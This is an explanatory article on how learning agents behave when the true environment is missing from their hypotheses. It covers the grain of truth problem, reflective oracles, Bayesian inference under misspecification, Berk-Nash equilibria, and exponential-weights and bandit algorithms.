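# How an agent can learn when the true environment is not among its hypotheses

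## What does it mean for the truth to be missing from an agent's hypotheses?

A learning agent usually starts with a list of hypotheses about its surroundings and adjusts its trust in each as data come in. Most theorems guaranteeing that such an agent succeeds assume that one hypothesis on the list is exactly right. Learning theorists call a problem realisable when that assumption holds and non-realisable when it fails. In practice it nearly always fails, because no list that a physical machine can work through contains a complete description of the machine's surroundings. Statisticians, economists and computer scientists have responded to this problem in different ways. Some researchers ask only that the learner match the best strategy in a fixed collection. Infra-Bayesianism, a framework developed by Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel, allows a hypothesis to describe part of the environment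 and leave the rest unspecified.

### Rounds, policies and hypotheses

The agent and its environment interact in rounds. Each round the agent takes an action, and the environment returns an observation and a reward, a number that the agent tries to make large. The history is the record of all actions, observations and rewards so far. *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein, 2016) defines a policy as a function that maps every history to a probability distribution over the agent's next action. It defines an environment as a function that maps every history, together with the newest action, to a probability distribution over the next observation and reward. Under this definition, an environment's response may depend on what the agent did in any earlier round, its behavior need never settle into a steady pattern, and it may contain other agents with policies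 of their own.

The bandit problem is a much simpler case. The agent picks one of several actions, called arms, and sees an outcome for that arm only. In *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits* (Kosoy and Pathak, 2026), the agent sees the whole outcome y of its arm x and computes its reward from a known function r(x, y).

Theorists score a learner by its regret, which is the total reward a benchmark would have collected over T rounds minus the learner's expected total. If the best arm gives an average reward of 0.7 per round and the learner's expected total over 1,000 rounds is 640, its regret against that arm is 60. A learner counts as successful when its regret grows more slowly than T, because its regret per round then shrinks towards zero. The benchmark is easy to choose when the truth is among the learner's hypotheses, but the choice becomes contentious when it is not.

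The hypothesis class is the set of environments that the agent treats as possible. A Bayesian agent also has a prior, which gives each hypothesis ν a weight w(ν). After each round, the agent multiplies each weight w(ν) by the probability that ν assigned to what just happened, then rescales the weights to sum to one. The agent's forecast is the weighted average of the hypotheses' forecasts, called the mixture and written ξ.

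The problem is realisable if the true environment μ belongs to the class. For a Bayesian agent with a countable class, the prior weight w(μ) must also be positive, in which case the prior contains a "grain of truth", however small. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues, 2025) uses a strong and a weak version of this condition on beliefs. The strong version requires positive weight on μ itself. The weak version requires absolute continuity, which means that any event with probability zero under the agent's belief distribution ξ must also have probability zero under μ.

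A short calculation shows why theorists are so attached to realisability. The mixture is a sum that includes the term for μ, so for every record x of any number of rounds,

ξ(x) ≥ w(μ) · μ(x).

Taking logarithms shows that the total shortfall of the agent's forecasts, compared with those of someone who knew μ from the start, is at most log(1/w(μ)). For a prior weight of one in a thousand, that is about ten bits over all time. Each badly wrong forecast uses up some of the ten bits, so on average the bad forecasts must die out. However, the bound covers only what the agent sees while following its own policy. *What is Inadequate about Bayesianism for AI Alignment* notes that the agent may stay wrong forever about what would have happened had it acted differently.

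Suppose a world produces two bits per round. The agent can assume nothing about how the first bit is chosen, but the second is always a copy of the first. The agent guesses each bit just before it appears and earns a point for every correct guess. An agent that knows the copying rule earns at least T points in T rounds, even if it knows nothing about how the first bits are chosen.

But the problem is realisable only if the class also contains the right law for the first bits. Suppose the agent lists every possible sequence of first bits for T rounds, each with its copies attached. That makes 2^T hypotheses. With equal weights of 2^−T, the bound above permits a shortfall of T bits in T rounds, or one bit per round. This is exactly the loss from guessing the first bit blind, so including the truth has gained the agent nothing on that bit. Over an unlimited run, the agent can't even include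 every sequence, because there are uncountably many and a prior can give positive weight to only countably many of them. The full description that realisability requires may therefore have no finite length, even though the copying rule can be written in one line.

### Why the class leaves out the world

The copied bits are a toy example, but real environments have the same problem for at least three reasons. The most obvious is that an exact description of the physical world would take more memory and computing time than any agent inside it has. In *Infra-Bayesianism Unwrapped*, adamShimi (2021) points out that a problem still counts as non-realisable when someone knows the true hypothesis but lacks the computing power to use it. *What is Inadequate about Bayesianism for AI Alignment* uses the term irreflexivity for the general limit that an agent cannot hold a hypothesis whose computational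 complexity exceeds its own.

A reader's comment under that post fairly objects that hypotheses too hard to evaluate can still be easy to tell apart. Suppose a learner must find out whether the graphs it submits are labelled with the size of their largest clique (a set of points all joined to one another) or of their largest independent set (a set of points with no joins between them). Both are very hard to compute in general, but the learner can settle the question with one query. It submits a graph of n points, all joined to one another, and gets back n if the labels are clique sizes or 1 if they are independent set sizes. The reply in the same thread grants this but calls it mostly immaterial, because nobody could write down a class that is feasible to learn and also contains an exact description of the real universe. That seems right, since in the graph example somebody who already knew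 the answer had narrowed the class to two candidates, and nobody can do that for the world at large.

The computation needed to model an environment matters more when the environment contains other agents, because the agent is then often not much bigger than its surroundings. *Reflective variants of Solomonoff induction and AIXI* (Fallenstein, Soares and Taylor, 2015) describes the failure to account for this as a fundamental flaw in Solomonoff induction and AIXI, the best-known ideals of learning. Solomonoff induction is a Bayesian predictor whose class contains every computable hypothesis, and AIXI is an agent built on it. Neither is itself computable, so a world with two AIXI agents is missing from the class of both, and neither agent has a correct model of the other.

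The worst case is an environment that contains a copy of the learner or a good predictor of it. Kosoy and Pathak mention that two players may run similar source code, or that one may be able to forecast the other's moves. Nachbar (1996), in *Prediction, Optimization, and Learning in Repeated Games*, constructs an opponent for any rule that forecasts the opponent's next move from the history. The opponent plays Left whenever the rule gives Left a probability of one half or less, and Right otherwise, so the forecast is off by at least one half in every round. An opponent who can run the learner's program can play this strategy. A learner can contain its own source code, but if it tried to forecast its predictor by simulation, it would have to simulate a copy of itself, which would simulate the predictor, and so on without end.

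### The grain of truth problem

Economists studied this regress long before alignment researchers did, using repeated games in which the same players play the same game forever. Each player sees all past moves, knows their own payoffs and discounts future rewards. In a Nash equilibrium, no player can gain by changing their strategy alone, and in an ε-Nash equilibrium, no player can gain more than ε by doing so. Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer proved in 1993 that learning can lead players to approximate equilibrium, without assuming equilibrium at the outset. If every player plays a best reply to their beliefs about the others, and those beliefs contain a grain of truth about the strategies actually used, then after some finite time, play looks almost exactly like that of an ε-Nash equilibrium.

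The theorem does not establish where beliefs with that grain come from. Kosoy and Pathak illustrate the difficulty with two players, Alice and Bob, who each assume that the other's strategy lies in some class H. A strategy that does well against everything in H may lie outside H, and if Alice plays one that does, Bob's assumption about her is false. The grain of truth problem is to find a large and natural class that contains the strategies of the agents who use it as their hypothesis class.

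Small classes of this kind do exist. In the prisoner's dilemma, each player gains by defecting whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. Leike and colleagues consider the class of strategies that cooperate until round t or until the opponent defects, and defect from then on. A Bayesian who expects an opponent from this class does best to cooperate until the opponent's defection seems close enough, then defect just before it. This strategy is also in the class, whatever the Bayesian's prior. If the class also includes Tit for Tat, which cooperates first and then repeats the opponent's last move, it no longer contains the best reply.

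The mechanism is easier to follow in matching pennies, where it can be traced move by move. Alice and Bob each show heads or tails; Alice wins if the coins match and Bob wins if they differ. Suppose the hypothesis class contains only the four strategies that repeat a fixed pattern of two moves: HH, HT, TH and TT. Each player is sure that the other uses one of these strategies and gives each a positive probability, so two rounds are enough to reveal the pattern. From round three on, Alice's only best reply is to copy Bob's move from two rounds earlier, and Bob's is to play the opposite of Alice's move from two rounds earlier.

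Neither strategy repeats a fixed pattern, because each depends on the opponent's moves. As a result, one player's hypotheses are all ruled out in round three, whatever happened before. If the coins matched in round one, Bob's third move is the opposite of Alice's first and so differs from his own first, which rules out all four of Alice's hypotheses. If the coins differed in round one, Alice's third move copies Bob's first and so differs from her own first, which rules out all of Bob's hypotheses. If both keep following their rules anyway, play settles into an eight-round cycle, which no two-round pattern can represent.

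The natural fix is a bigger class, such as all deterministic strategies that look at the last two rounds. Two rounds of two coins make 16 possible situations, so apart from the opening moves there are 2^16, or 65,536, such strategies. These include the copying strategies. But to learn which one Bob uses, Alice has to keep track of how he behaved in each of the 16 situations. A strategy that looks only at the last two rounds can't do this, so her own strategy is outside the class. Nachbar proved that under any standard bound on complexity, if the players can learn to predict every strategy within the bound, their best replies exceed it.

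His argument starts with any deterministic strategy s for Alice in matching pennies. The class of strategies that Alice considers possible for Bob will contain the one that mismatches s every time, because that is s with heads and tails swapped, and a class that excluded so small a variant would be oddly narrow. Against this opponent, s loses every round, while tossing a fair coin would break even on average. If Alice can learn to predict the opponent, she will notice and switch, so s was not a best reply to her beliefs. A random strategy cannot be a best reply either, because every deterministic strategy it mixes over would then also be one, and the argument has ruled those out.

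In *Beliefs in Repeated Games*, Nachbar (2003) calls the mismatching strategy an "evil twin" and extends the result to players who settle for almost-best replies. In the published version, Nachbar (2005) identifies three properties of players' beliefs that cannot all hold in a large class of games. The properties are that the beliefs are learnable, meaning that each player comes to predict any strategy they thought possible; that they are diverse enough; and that they are consistent, meaning that each player has a best reply that the other thought possible. Real players may still predict each other, but Nachbar claims that caution alone cannot guarantee it, and that beliefs which do lead to it have some of the equilibrium built into them beforehand.

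Foster and Young (2001), in *On the impossibility of predicting the behavior of rational agents*, reached a related conclusion without restricting the players' priors. Wyeth and colleagues retell the argument with a game of matching pennies in which a small random amount is added to each payoff. A rational player randomises only when both moves have exactly equal value, and the random amounts make the probability of a tie zero. So the players don't randomise, and they either fail to predict each other or pass up a sure win.

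Some researchers in AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems pursue what people want, care about this problem because such systems must learn about people and other machines that their hypotheses cannot fully describe. *Attacking the grain of truth problem using Bayes Savage* says that without a solution, it seems impossible to prove reasonable guarantees, under nearly realistic assumptions, for methods that infer a person's goals from behaviour.

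### Reflective oracles

Leike and colleagues used a reflective oracle to construct a large class of hypotheses that does contain the agents that learn with it. In computability theory, an oracle is a black box that a program can query for answers it could not compute. A reflective oracle takes a program, an input and a number p, and reports whether the program outputs 1 on that input with probability above p. That program may itself query the oracle, which can lead to a version of the liar paradox. Suppose a program queries the oracle about whether it is more likely to output 1 or 0, then outputs whichever the oracle reports as less likely. Any deterministic answer would be false. But the oracle may answer at random when the true probability is exactly p. If it gives each answer with equal probability, the program outputs 1 with probability one half, and there is no contradiction.

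The hypothesis class then consists of every environment that some program with coin flips and access to the oracle can generate. (If a program might run forever without output, the oracle assigns the missing probability to one output or another.) The Bayesian mixture over the whole class is itself in the class, and a program with the oracle can play optimally in any environment of the class. To choose between two actions α and β, the agent can construct a program that outputs 1 with probability ½(V(α) − V(β) + 1), where V is the best achievable value after each action, and ask the oracle whether this probability exceeds one half. The oracle answers yes if α is better and no if β is better, and in a tie either action is optimal. A Bayesian agent over this class is therefore itself a program with coin flips and access to the oracle, so an environment containing several such agents is still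 in every agent's hypothesis class.

This doesn't contradict Nachbar's theorem, which requires the class to contain deterministic counterparts of its random strategies. Wyeth and colleagues show that this requirement fails here. In round t, their example strategy asks the oracle about the t-th program on a list of all programs and does the opposite of what that program would do. Every deterministic strategy in the class is on the list, so each one makes a move in some round that the example strategy would not. Foster and Young's argument fails for a different reason. The class is countable, so it can't allow for arbitrary small real-valued changes to the payoffs, and the oracle can influence the exact values enough to make two moves tie.

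No program can compute a reflective oracle outright, but Leike and colleagues prove that one such oracle is limit-computable, which means that a program can print an endless series of approximations that converge to the oracle's answers. The program searches a tree. At level k it fixes trial answers to the first k queries, runs the programs in those queries for k steps to look for contradictions, and backtracks when it finds one. The search eventually settles, but no one can tell whether it has done so yet. Neither the 2016 paper nor its successor bounds how long a good approximation takes.

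The 2016 paper also found that a grain of truth is not enough when the players don't know which game they are in. In its example, again matching pennies, one player repeats heads, heads, tails for ever and the other always shows heads, so the second loses two rounds in three. Suppose each player's prior puts high probability on getting zero reward for ever after any departure from their present habit. Both priors contain the truth, but neither player tries anything else, so neither learns that the penalty isn't real. Thompson sampling avoids this problem. The agent draws one environment at random according to its current beliefs, acts optimally for that environment over a stretch of rounds, then draws again, and the randomness makes it explore enough. If all players do this, the probability that each is within ε of a best reply tends to one in any computable game.

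The 2025 paper both repairs and extends the earlier work. According to Wyeth and colleagues, that work concentrated on unknown games and never correctly stated or proved a solution to Kalai and Lehrer's original problem, in which the game is known and the players are plain Bayesians. They construct a single belief that gives a grain of truth to every strategy in the class and show that players who hold it satisfy the conditions of the 1993 theorem. They also extend the oracle from two symbols to any finite alphabet and keep all the results limit-computable. Wyeth wrote in the announcement, *New Paper on Reflective Oracles & Grain of Truth Problem*, that the paper had not yet appeared in a journal, and listed one small erratum.

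Opinions differ on whether this result settles the matter. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit where two of the 2016 authors worked, announced in *New paper* (2016) that it resolved a longstanding open problem. Ten years later Kosoy and Pathak still list the problem as open "despite some recent progress". Both can be right, depending on which question is meant. A rich class can contain its own ideal learners, but there is little evidence on whether agents with ordinary computers could use such a class. One difficulty is that every player has to consult the same oracle, an assumption that Wyeth and colleagues themselves find hard to justify outside special cases such as an agent that models itself.

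The oracle doesn't help with the copied bits either. The enlarged class is still countable, and a program can compute each of its members in the limit. If the first bits follow no law that can be computed this way, the truth is still missing from the class, and the agent is no better able to say so. *Fixed points in mortal population games* suggests that an agent might instead avoid the problem by holding partial models of its opponents, which would let it believe in the copying rule without believing anything about the first bit.

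## What happens to a Bayesian agent whose hypotheses are all false?

A Bayesian agent whose hypotheses are all false still updates in the usual way, but the theorem that its forecasts will approach the truth no longer applies. If the data are independent from round to round, the agent usually becomes almost certain of the false hypothesis that best fits the data as a whole. In the process, it may discard a true and useful rule.

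### The step that needs the truth

The lost theorem measures error by relative entropy, or Kullback–Leibler divergence. Here μ is again the true environment and ξ is the agent's mixture. The relative entropy in a round is the expected value, under μ, of ln(μ(a)/ξ(a)), where a is the observation that occurs and μ(a) and ξ(a) are its probabilities under the two forecasts. It is zero when the forecasts agree and positive otherwise.

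The probability of a whole record x is the product of the probabilities of its rounds, so the logarithm of the ratio for the record is a sum over rounds:

ln(μ(x)/ξ(x)) = Σ ln(μ(x_t | past)/ξ(x_t | past)).

Taking the expectation under μ turns the right-hand side into the total expected relative entropy. This total is at most ln(1/w(μ)), because the earlier inequality ξ(x) ≥ w(μ) · μ(x) bounds the left-hand side. Lattimore, Hutter and Sunehag credit this bound to Ray Solomonoff and Marcus Hutter in *Concentration and Confidence for Discrete Bayesian Sequence Predictors* (2013). The bound also implies that the forecasts converge to the truth with probability one. When the class contains every computable hypothesis, as in Solomonoff induction, the guarantee covers any computable environment (*A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction*, 2011).

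Splitting the record into rounds and taking the expectation are both legitimate for any μ at all. Realisability enters only with the inequality, because the mixture contains the term w(μ) · μ(x) only if μ is in the class. If it is not, the same inequality still holds for every hypothesis ν that is in the class, and the calculation gives

total error of ξ ≤ ln(1/w(ν)) + total error of ν.

So the agent forecasts almost as well as its best hypothesis. But if that hypothesis is wrong by a fixed amount in every round, the bound's last term grows in proportion to the number of rounds, and the bound no longer guarantees that the agent's errors shrink to zero.

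### The nearest false hypothesis

Berk (1966), in *Limiting Behavior of Posterior Distributions when the Model is Incorrect*, showed that when every hypothesis is false, the posterior (the agent's weights after seeing the data) ends up, under certain conditions, inside a set he called the asymptotic carrier. Kleijn and van der Vaart (2006), in *Misspecification in Infinite-Dimensional Bayesian Statistics*, proved that for independent draws from one fixed distribution, the posterior concentrates near the hypotheses with the smallest relative entropy from the truth.

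Esponda and Pouzo (2014), in *Berk-Nash Equilibrium*, use two hypotheses to explain why the agent becomes nearly certain of the one with the lower relative entropy from the truth. Each observation multiplies the odds between the hypotheses by the ratio of the probabilities they assigned to it. The logarithm of the odds is therefore a constant set by the prior plus one term per observation. By the law of large numbers, the average of these terms tends to the difference between the two relative entropies, and even a small difference produces near-certainty after enough observations. So more data will usually correct a bad prior but, as Jewson (2026) observes in *Bayesian inference under model misspecification*, will generally not correct a wrong model.

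Berk also showed that the carrier may contain several hypotheses, and that the posterior then need not converge. Suppose a coin is fair, but the agent believes that its chance of heads is either 0.6 or 0.4. Each head multiplies the odds in favour of 0.6 by 1.5 and each tail divides them by 1.5, so the odds depend only on how far heads are ahead. After 10,000 flips, a lead of 100 for one side is ordinary, and it shifts the odds by a factor of 1.5^100, or about 4 × 10^17. The agent will then be almost certain of one hypothesis, although both are equally far from the truth. If the flips continue forever, it will swing between near-certainty in one and in the other infinitely often.

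When observations are not independent, there may be no nearest hypothesis. *What is Inadequate about Bayesianism for AI Alignment* considers an agent who assumes that a coin has a fixed unknown bias. If the coin alternates between heads and tails, the agent's forecast settles at one half, which is the best it can do within its class. If the coin instead gives one head, then two tails, four heads, eight tails and so on, the forecast never settles. By the end of each long run, the agent gives a probability of about two thirds to the side that won't come up at all in the next run.

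### Ten rounds of copied bits

Even if the agent finds a nearest hypothesis, that hypothesis may be the wrong one to act on. Suppose the second bit of each round always equals the first, and the agent gives equal weight to two hypotheses. The copying hypothesis gives the first bit a 0.9 chance of being 1 and the second bit a 0.99 chance of matching it. The coin-flip hypothesis gives the first bit a 0.1 chance of being 1 and treats the second as a fair coin flip. Suppose also that the first bits all turn out to be 0.

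| Hypothesis | First bit is 0 | Second bit matches | Whole round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copying | 0.1 | 0.99 | 0.099 |
| Coin-flip | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.45 |

Each round multiplies the odds in favour of the coin-flip hypothesis by 0.45/0.099, or about 4.5. After ten rounds the odds are about 3.8 million to one. The agent now treats the second bit as a coin toss, although it started with a nearly perfect rule for that bit and the rule succeeded in all ten rounds. Each match only doubled the odds in favour of copying, while each 0 in the first position cut them by a factor of nine.

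Whether this matters depends on the rewards. If the agent earns a point for each bit it guesses correctly, it averages 1.5 points per round by following the coin-flip hypothesis and 1 by following the copying hypothesis. If only the second bit counts, it averages half a point with the coin-flip hypothesis and 1 point with the copying hypothesis. Bayes' rule favors the same hypothesis in both games, because relative entropy depends on everything the agent observes, whether or not it affects the reward.

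The first bits alone determine which hypothesis the agent ends up favouring. In the long run, it abandons the copying rule if fewer than about 34 per cent of the first bits are 1s, and keeps it if the share is higher. An opponent who controls the first bits can therefore make the agent abandon the copying rule, even though the opponent cannot break it.

The agent's own measures of confidence do not reveal the problem either. Lattimore and colleagues construct an upper bound on the agent's current forecasting error, which the agent can compute from its observations based on how much it still expects to learn. The bound is valid with high probability if the truth is in the class. In this example the agent expects to learn almost nothing after round ten, so the bound at the 99 per cent level is about 0.0001, while the actual relative entropy is 0.8 per round. Credible intervals (the ranges that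 hold a given share of the posterior) have a similar weakness, since according to Jewson they stop being valid confidence intervals when the model is false.

### Widening the class

A Bayesian can reply that the agent needed more than two hypotheses. It should have considered every combination of a rule for the first bit with a rule for the second, and given the two rules independent priors. The probabilities of the first bits then cancel when the agent compares copying with coin-flipping, and ten matches favour copying by 1.98^10, or about 930 to one. This works even if every rule for the first bit is false, but the agent's designer has to know in advance where to divide the observation into a part with a learnable rule and a part without one.

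Universal induction avoids that requirement by including every computable hypothesis. It was unclear whether this is enough when the first bits follow no computable law, because the truth is then still missing from the hypotheses. *Universal Prediction of Selected Bits* (Lattimore, Hutter and Gavane, 2011) answered the question after other experts had tried and failed for six years. The practical motive was classification. A program that learns to label pictures of letters needs a rule for labeling each picture, but nobody expects it to find a law that determines which picture comes next.

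Their main theorem concerns a computable function that takes the history and either predicts the next bit or abstains. If the function predicts infinitely often and is right every time it predicts, the universal mixture's probability for those bits tends to one. The bits it abstains on can be anything. The copying rule is such a function, so the mixture learns it.

The proof converts programs whose output breaks the rule into programs that stop at the first mistake, which the function locates exactly. Programs that stop after a given record hold a share of the weight of all programs whose output begins with that record. This share shrinks to zero as the record grows, so the weight on a wrong prediction does too.

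The theorem holds only if the mixture is normalised, meaning that the probabilities of 0 and 1 are rescaled to sum to one. Some programs stop or loop forever, so the plain mixture assigns some probability to the sequence ending. Lattimore and colleagues show that normalising matters, though researchers had usually treated it as a technicality. They construct a sequence of copied bits on which the plain mixture's probability for the second bit of each pair never converges to one.

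A Bayesian mixture can learn a partial rule even when all its hypotheses are false, and so can a learner built as a betting market. This is the strongest evidence against the view that Bayesian learning must fail here. However, the theorem gives no rate of convergence, so learning the rule could take astronomically long. The theorem covers rules without exceptions, and the paper leaves open whether the mixture also learns a rule that holds only with some probability, such as a bit that matches 99 per cent of the time. The predictor is also incomputable, and it only observes rather than choosing actions.

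An agent running on a real computer can consider only a relatively small class of hypotheses. Adding more hypotheses within the computer's limits still leaves out the true environment, and it can make the agent perform worse.

*Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models* (Grünwald and van Ommen, 2014) shows a Bayesian agent failing at regression, the task of predicting a number y from other numbers x. In the simplest experiment, half the points scatter randomly around the line y = 0 and the other half lie exactly at the origin. The agent considers polynomials up to degree 50 and wrongly assumes the same amount of noise everywhere. The line y = 0 is one of these polynomials and has substantial prior weight, but with 100 points the agent prefers a wavy curve that predicts badly. If it sees only the noisy points, it does very well.

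The paper's main experiment uses up to 50 or up to 100 input variables, four of which matter. The extra variables do no harm when the noise assumption is correct, but when it is false, the agent needs far more data to recover with a limit of 100 variables than with a limit of 50. The results suggest that the agent would never recover with no limit, though the paper doesn't prove this.

The theorem that the posterior concentrates on the nearest hypothesis does not rule this out, because it has technical conditions that large classes can violate. The failure arises because a weighted average of many wavy curves can imitate noise that varies from place to place, which no single hypothesis in the class can do. The average may then assign the data higher probabilities than the best single hypothesis does, so the posterior need not concentrate on that hypothesis, and the average predicts y itself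 poorly. Grünwald and van Ommen admit that they chose the example to be nasty, and whether real data often behave this way was an open question when they wrote.

### Slowing the update

They repair this by making the agent learn more slowly. Before multiplying a hypothesis's weight by the probability it gave to the data, the agent raises that probability to a power η, called the learning rate. Setting η to 1 gives the ordinary Bayes' rule, and setting it to 0 stops the agent from learning at all. Statisticians call the resulting distribution a tempered posterior.

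η is hard to choose because the best value depends on the unknown truth. The SafeBayes algorithm tries a series of values from 1 down to 1/256. For each value, it goes through the data in order and computes the expected loss on the next point for a single hypothesis drawn at random from the current posterior. The loss is minus the logarithm of the probability that the hypothesis gave to the point. SafeBayes adds up these expected losses and keeps the η with the lowest total. A more orthodox Bayesian would score the averaged forecast instead, but this tends to select an η close to 1, because the averaged forecast can be good even when the individual hypotheses predict badly.

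In the polynomial example, SafeBayes chose a rate of about 0.4 and stayed close to the flat line. Across their main experiments, Grünwald and van Ommen found that SafeBayes did slightly worse than ordinary Bayes when the model was right and far better when the model was wrong. Grünwald proved in 2012 that the method finds the nearest hypothesis if the data are independent, the prior puts enough weight near that hypothesis, and the probabilities that any two hypotheses give an outcome differ by at most a fixed factor. The proof applies to the average of the posteriors over all rounds so far.

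Tempering does not help with the copied bits, however. With η at 0.1, the agent reaches the odds of 3.8 million to one after 100 rounds instead of ten, and any fixed positive rate eventually leads to the same belief. SafeBayes would not choose a lower rate here, because the coin-flip hypothesis scores better in every round and the fastest update reaches it soonest. Tempering helps an agent that fails to find the nearest hypothesis, but this agent found it easily.

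A more radical change is to replace the score. Jewson reviews methods that multiply each weight by e^(−loss), where the loss can be any measure of how badly a hypothesis performed. If the loss is the expected number of wrong guesses about the second bit, the copying hypothesis has a loss of zero and the coin-flip hypothesis has a loss of 0.5 per round. After ten rounds the odds are e^5, or about 150 to one, in favour of copying.

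This solves the example, but it changes what the weights mean. Doubling the loss would keep the hypotheses in the same order but raise the odds to about 22,000 to one, so the agent's degree of confidence is arbitrary until someone calibrates it. The designer also has to know which errors will matter. And if the agent sees only the outcome of the action it took, it cannot directly score a hypothesis that would have led it to act differently.

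### False beliefs that produce their own evidence

When an agent's actions affect what it observes, its false beliefs guide its actions, and the resulting data determine which false belief fits best. Esponda and Pouzo call a stable outcome of this process a Berk-Nash equilibrium. In this equilibrium, the agent's strategy is optimal given its belief, and the belief puts all its weight on the hypotheses nearest the truth. Distance from the truth is the relative entropy averaged over actions, with each action weighted by how often the strategy takes it.

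One of their examples is a monopolist with no costs who can charge 2 or 10. On average she sells 34 units at the low price and 2 at the high one, so her average revenue is 68 at the low price and 20 at the high one. She believes that average sales are a − b × price, with a between 33 and 40 and b between 3 and 3.5. The values that fit average sales at both prices, a = 42 and b = 4, lie outside these ranges.

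If the seller always charges 2, her best fit is a = 40 and b = 3, which predicts that she would sell 10 units at the high price and earn 100, so she should switch. But if she always charges 10, every line that fits her sales implies that the low price would earn more. The only equilibrium is to charge the low price in 35 rounds out of 36 while believing that a = 40 and b = 10/3, which makes both prices appear to earn about 66.7. She expects to sell 6.7 units at the high price and actually sells about 2, but she charges it too rarely for those rounds to outweigh the rest of her data. This persistent false belief costs her only about 1.3 per round.

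In a second example, the damage has no such limit. An instructor watches a student perform, praises or criticises, and then watches the student perform again. The two performances are independent, so a poor one tends to precede a better one whatever the instructor does. But the instructor attributes the change to his feedback and concludes that criticism works and praise backfires. He therefore criticises more and reserves praise for exceptional performances. The drop after these is the largest, which seems to confirm that praise does harm. If he doesn't mind criticising good work unfairly, he ends up criticising everyone.

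Esponda and Pouzo prove that every game of the kind they study has a Berk-Nash equilibrium if it has finitely many actions and outcomes. They also prove that if behaviour settles down, it settles at one of these equilibria, provided the agents maximise their immediate reward, believe their surroundings are stationary and face small random variations in their payoffs. According to *Singular Equilibrium and Selection of Narratives* (2026), later work by Fudenberg, Lanzani and Strack narrowed the possible end points to a stricter kind of Berk-Nash equilibrium.

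More exploration does not reliably solve the problem. Thompson sampling explores enough when one of its hypotheses is true, but *Dynamic Decision-Making under Model Misspecification* (2026) describes a case with two actions and two false hypotheses in which each action produces data that favour the hypothesis under which that action is best. Thompson sampling then gets stuck on one action and its matching hypothesis, and which pair it gets stuck on depends on chance.

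### Checking the model

A Bayesian can also reply that a sensible agent would test its model, as statisticians usually do, and notice that something was wrong. In the copied-bit world, the agent would notice because ten matches in a row have a probability of only 1 in 1,024 under the coin-flip hypothesis. The monopolist could likewise compare her sales at the high price with her forecast.

Some false beliefs pass every such test because they concern actions the agent never takes. In the definition of Berk-Nash equilibrium, an action with zero frequency has zero weight, so beliefs about it can be as wrong as the class allows. Sensitivity analysis, another form of checking, repeats the calculation with slightly different models to see whether the conclusions change. But if the environment is too complex for any model the agent can run, the alternatives are also false, and they may all lead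 to the same conclusion because they share the same mistake.

A failed check also leaves open what to do next. A human statistician would think of a better model, but an agent with a fixed class has no other hypotheses to consider. In the copied-bit world, the copying hypothesis fails its own check even more badly, since it gives ten 0s in the first position a probability of one in ten billion. An agent that discarded every hypothesis that failed would have none left. It would do better to keep the copying hypothesis's rule for the second bit and drop its forecast for the first, but Bayes' rule can't do this because it gives each hypothesis a single weight.

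## Is it enough to compete with the best strategy in a fixed list?

An agent can keep a list of strategies and try to earn nearly as much as the best one, without assuming anything about its environment. Learning theorists call this agnostic learning. It works well when the agent has a few actions, each affecting only the current round. Its guarantees weaken or become meaningless when actions have lasting effects or the list is very long.

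Li (2025), in *Agnostic Reinforcement Learning*, takes supervised learning as the model case. The learner sees labelled examples and must return a rule whose error rate on new examples is within ε of the lowest in a given class of rules. No rule in the class has to be accurate. If the best one errs on 30 per cent of examples, the learner may err on up to 30 per cent plus ε. Choosing the rule with the fewest mistakes on the sample is close to optimal, and it succeeds for exactly those classes with a finite Vapnik–Chervonenkis dimension, which is the largest number of points that the rules in the class can label in every possible way. Straight lines in the plane can split some sets of three points in all eight ways but no set of four in all sixteen, so their dimension is three.

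This theory still assumes that the examples are independent draws from one fixed distribution. An environment that changes over time, or that reacts to the agent, breaks that assumption.

### Exponential weights

Prediction with expert advice does not assume a fixed distribution. The agent has a list of N strategies, called "experts", that each recommend an action in every round. It starts by giving every strategy a weight of 1. In each round it follows strategy i with probability p_i, which is the weight of i divided by the total weight W. It then learns the loss ℓ_i, between 0 and 1, that each strategy i would have had in that round, and multiplies the strategy's weight by e^(−ηℓ_i), where η is a learning rate. If the loss is minus the logarithm of the probability that the strategy gave to the actual outcome, and η is 1, this update is Bayes' rule.

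The proof that this works follows the total weight W, which starts at N. Let L* be the total loss of the best strategy and L the agent's expected total loss. After T rounds the best strategy has a weight of e^(−ηL*), and W is at least as large as this one term, so

ln(W_end/N) ≥ −ηL* − ln N.

The Bayesian bound relied on the same step. For the other direction, each round multiplies W by the average of e^(−ηℓ_i) under the agent's probabilities. A standard inequality, Hoeffding's lemma, shows that the logarithm of this average is at most −η times the agent's expected loss in the round, plus η²/8. Adding up the rounds gives

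ln(W_end/N) ≤ −ηL + η²T/8.

Together the two inequalities give L − L* ≤ (ln N)/η + ηT/8. Setting η to √(8 ln N/T) makes the right side √(T ln N/2). With 1,000 strategies and 10,000 rounds, the agent loses at most 186 points more than the best strategy, or less than 0.02 per round. Doubling the list raises the bound only to 195.

This argument does not rely on a true environment. The losses can be any numbers between 0 and 1, even ones chosen by an opponent who has seen all the agent's past actions and its current probabilities. But the opponent must not see the agent's current random draw. An agent that chooses between two actions by a deterministic rule could lose all T rounds to an opponent like Nachbar's evil twin, although one of the two actions, played every round, would have lost at most half of them.

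Exponential weights also handles the copied bits, where Bayes' rule could discard a perfect rule for the second bit. Suppose the list has four strategies, and two of them predict the second bit by copying the actual first bit. One of these two always guesses 0 for the first bit, and the other always guesses 1. Whatever the first bits are, one of the two gets at least half of them right and all of the second bits right, so it scores at least 15,000 points in 10,000 rounds. Scores now run from 0 to 2 per round, so the regret bound doubles to 167. The agent's expected score is therefore at least 14,833 points without any hypothesis about the first bits, but this depends on someone having put a copying strategy on the list.

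### Learning from one action at a time

In a bandit problem the agent sees only the loss of the arm it played, so it cannot update every weight directly. The Exp3 algorithm ("exponential weights for exploration and exploitation") instead estimates the loss of every arm. The agent draws an arm from its current probabilities, divides the loss it sees by that arm's probability, and gives every other arm an estimate of zero (*Regret Analysis of Stochastic and Nonstochastic Multi-armed Bandit Problems*, 2012). An arm with probability 0.1 and loss 0.5 gets an estimate of 5 in one round out of ten, on average, and 0 in the rest, so its mean estimate is the correct 0.5. The agent then runs exponential weights on these estimates (*Introduction to Online Convex Optimization*, 2019).

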